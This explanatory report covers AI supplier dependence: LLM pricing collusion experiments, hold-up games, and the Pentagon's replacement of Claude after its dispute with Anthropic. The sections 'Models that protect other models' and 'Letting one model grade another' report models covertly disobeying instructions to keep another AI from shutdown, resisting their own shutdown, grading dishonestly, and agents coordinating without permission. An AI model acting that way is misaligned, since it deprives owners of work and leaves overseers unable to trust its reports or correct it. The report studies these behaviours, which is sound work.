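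share of seller i = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + Σ e^((2 − pⱼ)/0.25))

The sum covers all the sellers, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. If two sellers both charge 1.93, each earns about 0.34 per potential customer, which is the most they can earn together. If one cuts its price to 1.67, it earns about 0.41 and the other's profit falls to 0.20. If both keep cutting until neither gains by going lower, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22.

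The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate. They kept prices high by punishing a price cut for a while and then gradually returning to cooperation. Calvano and colleagues found the same behavior when the sellers had different costs and when the number of sellers changed.

Critics questioned whether firms would use such programs, since Q-learning takes long and costly training and a competitor can easily exploit the result. Language models don't need that training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the same market. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Neither was told the demand formula or that its competitor was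 also a computer program.

Fish and colleagues ran the game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. The first set led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The extra sentence in the second set added no new information, because models given the first set also answered correctly when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price sells more. The wording seems to have changed which considerations the models acted on.

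One of those considerations was the risk of a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound games to an early round and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model set much higher prices. They found similar collusion when they repeated the main experiment with the newer GPT-5.2.

An owner could face this problem if two developers let AI agents set their prices. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival's offer left the owner with 80 a month. Any increase in the rival's price would reduce that 80 by the same amount, and an ordinary instruction to maximise profit might be enough to make the rival's agent raise it.

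### Markets that mix developers

Two copies of GPT-4 have the same habits, so their games can't show what would happen between rival developers' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this with four sellers, each running the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as the service allowed. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee measures collusion as:

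(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The last column of the table shows how well the buyers did, on a scale from 0 (as badly as under a monopoly) to 1 (as well as under competition).

| Sellers | Collusion | Average price | Buyers' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
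| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Mixing models from different developers didn't reliably reduce collusion. The collusion measure averaged 0.40 in same-model markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude colluded more when mixed than either did in same-model markets. Only the market with models from all four developers was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

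Mixing looks better when judged by prices, which matter more to an owner than the sellers' profits. The average price was 2.08 in same-model markets, 1.77 in markets with two developers and 1.41 in the one market with all four. But much of the drop from 2.08 to 1.77 comes from the GPT sellers, whose prices drifted so far above the monopoly price in GPT-only markets that they lost money as well as customers. Without the markets that included GPT, the averages are 1.90 for one developer and 1.82 for two.

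The choice of second developer made a larger difference. Buyers facing Claude sellers paid 2.08 on average when the other two sellers ran Gemini, but 1.56 when they ran DeepSeek.

Retaliation probably wasn't the main reason prices stayed high in these markets. Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 in every game and Claude sellers at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped changing them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time and Claude sellers 18 per cent. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games the sellers stayed at 3.00, which looks more like a shared habit than a strategy, since each earned less than half the competitive profit.

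A rival can exploit such a habit. When DeepSeek sellers shared a market with Gemini sellers, they settled on prices about six cents lower and earned considerably more, because Gemini rarely responded. A developer with a more alert pricing agent would have good reason to undercut, which is what an owner wants from a second source. But stronger models might also retaliate more consistently, and Lee tested only the cheapest ones.

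In some markets, firms choose how much to produce and gain by jointly producing less, which resembles withholding work more than keeping prices high does. Lee describes an experiment of this kind by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms run by OpenAI models each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) built on that experiment with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. By Lee's account, pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did.

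If two models divided an owner's tasks this way, each doing good work only on its own share, the owner could still get everything done. But the owner would have only one good result for each task, and no good alternative if either developer raised its price.

Other differences between sellers may matter more than who trained the model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran sellers on versions of DeepSeek's R1, so their experiment doesn't compare developers. Two sellers with long-term goals kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices. It was 21 per cent when a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one.

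Adding sellers lowered prices, but only from the fourth seller on. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. In the experiments with human participants, collusion already fell when a third firm was added. An owner usually can't add several developers just to influence prices, but it can negotiate privately with each one, so their pricing agents have less information about each other.

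### Hold-up between two models

The sellers in the pricing games all gained from keeping prices up. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used games in which the two models had opposing interests. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product to one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then names a price. If the buyer offers $1,000, the seller loses $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing, so it accepts. A seller that expects this won't adapt the product, and the two parties miss a joint gain of $4,000.

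An option contract can prevent this. Suppose the buyer may purchase at $15,000, and there is no sale if it declines. It will use the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so the seller adapts it and makes $7,000. If the buyer can instead let the option lapse and make a lower offer, the seller loses that protection. People still adapt fairly often in such a game, as Hoppe and Schmitz had found in a laboratory experiment. Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the same game:

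| Contract | People: seller adapts | Models: seller adapts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, buyer may renegotiate | 67.2% | 0% |

The models' choices match what economic theory predicts for each contract. When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit, which they did for every contract except the fixed price, sellers made the same choices about whether to adapt. In some games, the option price was so low that the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, so adapting would have wasted money. No seller adapted in those games, so the models weren't simply repeating a textbook answer about options.

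Opus and Sol repeatedly missed the extra $4,000, which is some evidence against the idea that capable models will cooperate whenever they would jointly gain. But each game was played only once, the buyer could not commit to a fair price, and each model represented a different party. Models that dealt with each other for months might behave more like the sellers in the pricing games.

Another of their tests is closer to the case of the insurer that rebuilt its procedures around one supplier. The model was the buyer and had to decide how much to invest before a simple program set the price. Opus and Sol invested nothing under these terms, but always chose the most profitable investment when they could set the price themselves.

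Two cheaper models did much worse when they could name the price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of about $89,000 of the $137,000 it could have made, mostly by offering the program far more than it would have accepted. An owner that lets a cheap model negotiate with its developers could lose much of the benefit of having a second source. None of these games included a second seller, so they don't show how well one would have protected the buyer.

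### Models that protect other models

In the market and contract games, the experimenters gave the models a goal or spelled out the payoffs. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether models would pursue a goal that nobody had assigned. The researchers gave a model a task, such as assessing another AI's work, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if done faithfully. They didn't ask the model to protect the other AI, and only let it learn about its past dealings with that AI.

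All eight models tested, from six developers, disobeyed their instructions so that another AI would keep running. The rate reached 99 per cent in some conditions. It was higher when the other AI had been cooperative, but models also protected some that had been uncooperative. The 99 per cent is a maximum, so an owner can't use it to estimate how often models would do this in ordinary work.

Most of the models acted covertly. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes an exception from an earlier version of the study, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to the shutdown and called them unethical. An owner would at least notice such a refusal.

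The researchers don't know why the models behave this way. The models might be playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, or overgeneralizing a lesson about avoiding harm. They might also have some real tendency to preserve other AI systems. The cause matters because a model that is playing a role in an obviously dramatic scenario might not protect other AIs in routine office work. But when the researchers tested some scenarios in software that companies use to run AI agents, a later Gemini model still frequently protected the other AI.

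Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with five of the eight models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size varied. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, so Google may have changed the model.

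In the replication, four of the models also assessed a human colleague who would be fired for a low score. They protected the human about as much as the AI, with no significant difference. This is good evidence against a strong loyalty specifically to other AI systems. It fits better with a general reluctance to harm a colleague, which a model could have learned from people.

A small difference could have gone unnoticed, however. The replication's write-up mostly gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and past relationship, but one table gives 100. If about half the runs show the behaviour, a single comparison with 50 runs on each side can't reliably distinguish a difference of up to about 20 percentage points from chance. With 100 runs on each side, the limit is about 14 points.

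### Letting one model grade another

Some companies already have one AI agent assess the work of others. An owner might do the same with two rival models, and replace the first if the second gives it low marks. If the second model protects the first, its marks will be too generous when the first model's work is bad enough to justify replacing it.

Suppose the first model deliberately does 100 tasks badly, and the second would normally notice 60 of them. If the second also withholds work by covering up half of those 60, the owner hears about only 30 and may conclude that the first model is good enough to keep.

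A grader from another developer may not solve this, since models from all six developers showed some protective behaviour. Choosing a different grader makes it easier to reduce the other known bias, which is that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

An owner can reduce this risk further by limiting what the grader knows. In the experiments, the models knew what would happen to the other AI and had information about their past dealings with it. A grader that sees only an unlabelled piece of work, with no mention of a shutdown or replacement, has much less reason to protect anyone. The owner can collect the marks and decide separately whether to shut down or replace the AI.

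Protecting another AI is different from agreeing with it to withhold work. In the study, one model acted alone. The other AI offered nothing in return, and the two didn't agree on a plan. The researchers also made the task conflict directly with keeping the other AI running, which wouldn't happen if an owner gave two models the same insurance claim.

The conflict could arise if the second model learned that doing its work well would lead the owner to shut down the first. It might then do the work badly to protect the first model, and both would be withholding work without having agreed to. This is a plausible extension of the findings, but the study didn't test it. An owner can largely avoid the risk by not telling either model what depends on the comparison.

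Another reason not to tell a model about its rival is that mentioning another AI can make a model more likely to resist its own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, gave four models scenarios involving a decision about their own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted 1 per cent of the time when the scenario didn't mention another AI and 43 per cent when it did. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2 to 83 per cent. But the four models fell into three groups, one of which complied fully, so the choice of model matters here too.

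Yang also refers to tests in which models with more autonomy behaved worse when they faced replacement, so threatening to replace a model may not improve its work. But the threat may not be the main cause of the bad behaviour. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced much of it in earlier shutdown tests to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost disappeared without that wording, which companies rarely use. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts didn't contain such wording.

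An owner also can't assume that models will work separately just because nobody told them to work together. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's internal agents set up a way to communicate without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. These agents all came from one developer, so the incident is little evidence of whether a rival's model would have joined them.

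## What happened when AI suppliers cut off or restricted customers

Since 2025, AI developers have restricted or cut off several large customers. In each case below, people at a company or in a government made the decision. The cases therefore provide good evidence about withdrawal and about refusals that follow a developer's rules, but little evidence about whether a model would withhold work for ends of its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the most informative case, because a very large customer had to replace one developer's model with others while fighting a war.

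### Four contracts and one working model

In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Reuters reports that such agreements were worth up to $200 million each. The department nominally had three alternatives to any one supplier, but Emil Michael, its technology chief, later said that it had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called this a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the model might have fallen behind its rivals.

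A contract with a second developer gives an owner little protection until staff can use that developer's model for real work. On a classified network, somebody first has to approve the model and connect it to the software that holds the data. Claude was the first leading model to be approved and connected on such a network.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the Pentagon could use Claude for. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account in a court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

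Anthropic considered those two uses unsafe. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that a buyer must be free to use a technology for any lawful purpose, and that a private vendor shouldn't dictate military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

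Either side could accuse the other of hold-up. The Pentagon depended on Claude by then, and Anthropic wouldn't give up control over two kinds of use. But if Anthropic's petition is right, the Pentagon asked for new terms after the work had begun. It also threatened much more than the loss of a contract. Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, and then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and officials at first told them to cut all commercial ties with the company.

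### Seven months to replace Claude

Hegseth announced the label on 27 February and gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | The Pentagon announces agreements with seven other firms | 63 |
| 27 August | The six-month deadline passes | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 per cent of classified work has moved | 195 |
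| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | 220 |

The seven firms were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and a start-up called Reflection. The Pentagon said a wider range of suppliers would help it avoid "vendor lock", CNA reported. But it probably had only three developers to choose from for a model close to Claude's level. Microsoft and Amazon mainly sell computing and access to other developers' models, and Nvidia mainly sells chips.

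Accounts of the move differ. Michael said on 10 September that all the work on Maven, the platform on which the Pentagon organises its intelligence data, had moved "months ago". But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter said that the department was still using Claude in the last week of September or the first days of October, including in operations against Iran. Several of them also said that Claude was built into Maven, but it isn't clear whether they meant that the department was still using it there that week. Both accounts could be true if the late use fell within the 10 per cent left over from Michael's 90 per cent figure. He didn't explain what that figure measured, and he was defending his own programme.

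The evidence on quality is weaker. In May, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. By September, according to Michael, people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both reports could be accurate, since OpenAI had released new models in between. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed this largely on features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect a model to their email.

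Nobody has published a comparison of Claude and its replacements on the same military tasks. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The public therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon's outside option was worth 95 or 60, to use the numbers from the earlier bargaining example.

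The department took about six and a half months to move 90 per cent of the work, and just over seven to finish. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such models are "not just plug and play". Some of the delay may have been by choice, since staff preferred Claude and the dispute was in court for most of that time.

The Pentagon could move slowly because Claude kept working. If Claude had stopped on 27 February and the work had moved to other models at a steady rate over 220 days, the department would have lost the equivalent of 110 days of work. It would surely have hurried, but even a move three times as fast would have lost it more than a month's work at the start of a war. The second source that Michael describes did not exist in time for this dispute, so it is a protection only against the next one.

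### Whether the other developers withheld too

The dispute also tested whether rival developers would refuse the same work, because OpenAI and Google had publicly drawn similar lines.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three limits, which OpenAI says several other leading developers generally share. Google has also set limits on military work. It left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and promised that year not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. In February 2026, Google pulled out of a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

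| Developer | Limits it had stated | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Refused "all lawful uses" |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons; no high-stakes automated decisions | Reportedly any lawful purpose, with its limits written into the contract by its own account |
| Google | No AI for weapons (2018 to 2025) | Reportedly any lawful government purpose, with no veto over operations |

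OpenAI and Google both signed, although an owner going by the public statements would have expected OpenAI to refuse along with Anthropic and might have been unsure about Google. OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the label. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic refused.

How much OpenAI gave up is in dispute. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contract contains its limits, and it repeated them in a set of principles in July. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had offered no proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called its claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

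In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 quotes an OpenAI statement about its contract with the Pentagon. According to the statement, the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. If this is the main protection, the contract forbids little that was lawful when OpenAI signed. OpenAI also relies on its own safety systems and on having staff involved, which could restrict the Pentagon more than the wording does.

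According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, Google and the Pentagon agree in their contract that the AI system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. Tom's Hardware adds that Google must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson defended the deal as a responsible approach on industry-standard terms.

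The rivals took the business, as the theory of second sourcing predicts. The developers withheld together far less than their stated policies suggested they would. But this is only one case, and their choices weren't independent, because the Pentagon made the same demand of all of them and had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Fortune notes that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing. Developers with similar policies might hold to them when dealing with a customer that lacks the Pentagon's power, such as an insurer.

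A model trained to refuse requests about targeting may also go on refusing even after its developer has signed a contract allowing them. The clause on Google's filters suggests that the Pentagon anticipated this problem.

The Pentagon also gave up some of the benefit of having several suppliers when it excluded Anthropic altogether. It can now make OpenAI, Google and SpaceX compete with one another, but it can't offer any of their work to Anthropic, whose model many of its staff had preferred.

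### What the courts decided

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply risk, temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into the copies of Claude that ran in national security systems. If that is right, Anthropic probably couldn't have switched those copies off overnight.

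Lin didn't question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her March ruling, where she wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate label on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. The law behind this label covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon didn't need to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

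ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". That makes sense for an owner measuring its losses, because a refusal does the same damage whether it comes from principle or spite. But an owner looking for a second supplier needs to know the reason, because a rival is less likely to share one developer's policy than a habit learned from common training data.

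Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

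Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's order against the other label stands. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain. His claim is narrower than the October statement that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

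### Whether Claude withheld work for ends of its own

The appeals court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). So the Pentagon faced open refusals by the model as well as contractual limits. These refusals appear to have come from Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent certain tasks.

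The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might do something worse and alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon believed the contract allowed. Even then, Anthropic would be the one withholding the work. Neither ruling depended on a claim that Claude had aims of its own.

There is no public evidence that any deployed model has withheld work from a customer for its own ends. The known examples of models deliberately underperforming or protecting one another come from experiments. This is only modestly reassuring, because hidden underperformance would rarely be noticed without tests designed to expose it, and few customers are likely to have run any.

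### Two customers with new owners

Windsurf and Cursor make software for writing code with models from several AI developers. Each had trouble with one of those developers because of which company was acquiring it.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. The press was reporting that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf still had models from Google and OpenAI, and its customers could still use Claude in Windsurf by paying Anthropic directly. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

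Cursor had much longer to prepare. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in mid-August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and wouldn't supply any new ones in the meantime. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

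The notice period was 76 days, which at the Pentagon's average pace would have been enough to move about a third of its work. But Cursor already offered other developers' models, and its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's accounted for only 5 per cent of its AI traffic, according to Casey Hart (2026), in *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*. Truell had an interest in playing down the loss, and a share of traffic can understate a model's value if customers save it for their hardest tasks. Even so, Cursor was in a far better position than an owner with one working model.

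OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, will get OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, and that OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses its models and their output.

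OpenAI may therefore have used the threat of withdrawal to get better terms, although neither company has disclosed the price or explained the change. The news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted OpenAI as a customer for its data centres, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. If the first guess is right, the premium that Klein, Crawford and Alchian describe worked, because OpenAI had too much future business to lose.

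Each developer gave a reason other than money for cutting off its customer, and neither reason applied to the customer's other suppliers. OpenAI's possible purchase of Windsurf, for example, gave Google no reason to stop serving it. A second supplier is therefore good protection against this kind of withdrawal. An owner can protect itself further by asking for a long notice period and checking what its contract says about a change of ownership.

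### Failures that reach several suppliers at once

Other events affect several developers at once. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web. Many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude for several hours. An owner that used each as the other's backup through their websites would have lost both, no matter how differently OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. An owner can guard against this by having another route to at least one of the models, such as a cloud company that hosts it on separate infrastructure. Buying the same model from two hosts would also help in such an outage.

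Backups can also fail because too many customers turn to them at once. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. Nobody confirmed this, but any owner that expects a rival to absorb its work at short notice faces this risk. Reserving capacity in advance would reduce the risk but cost money.

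Rival developers may depend on each other's computers too. According to Clubic, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was paying SpaceX, which also makes Grok, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. An owner might pair Claude with Grok because their developers compete and have very different policies, but one accident could still slow both. SpaceX could also put pressure on Anthropic by raising the rent or refusing to renew, and the owner would have no say.

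Governments can also influence many developers at once. Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" applied to the Pentagon's AI contracts generally and pushed developers to deliver more. A government could use the same power to make every developer withhold, for example by forbidding them all to serve some group of customers. Customers who had already downloaded a model's weights might still be protected, if they could lawfully run the model.

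A government can also cut customers off from a supplier they want to keep. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, including agencies that had no dispute with the company. Contractors working for the Pentagon also had to consider dropping Claude, so relying on one developer exposed them to a risk that came from their own customer.

### How many owners could switch

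The best available surveys suggest that many organisations use several models but few change developer. The two surveys date from mid-2025, so current figures could be quite different, and both come from firms that invest in AI developers. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, by Andreessen Horowitz, found that 37 per cent of the technology chiefs surveyed used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, by Menlo Ventures, reported that only 11 per cent of organisations had switched to another developer in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same developer.

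Neither figure measures how many owners have a working second source. Five models might all come from one or two developers. An organisation might also use one developer's model for programming and another's for customer service, without having tried either on the other's work. If one developer cut it off, it would already have a contract with the other and some trained staff, but it might still need months of testing. A low rate of switching is ambiguous too, because owners that could move easily may be satisfied with their current supplier.

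A better survey would ask each owner which important tasks it had run on a second developer's model in the past few months, how much worse the results were, and how long moving all of the work would take. The Pentagon, which had four contracts in July 2025, would have looked well protected in a survey that counted suppliers, but by Michael's account it would have had very few working alternatives to report.
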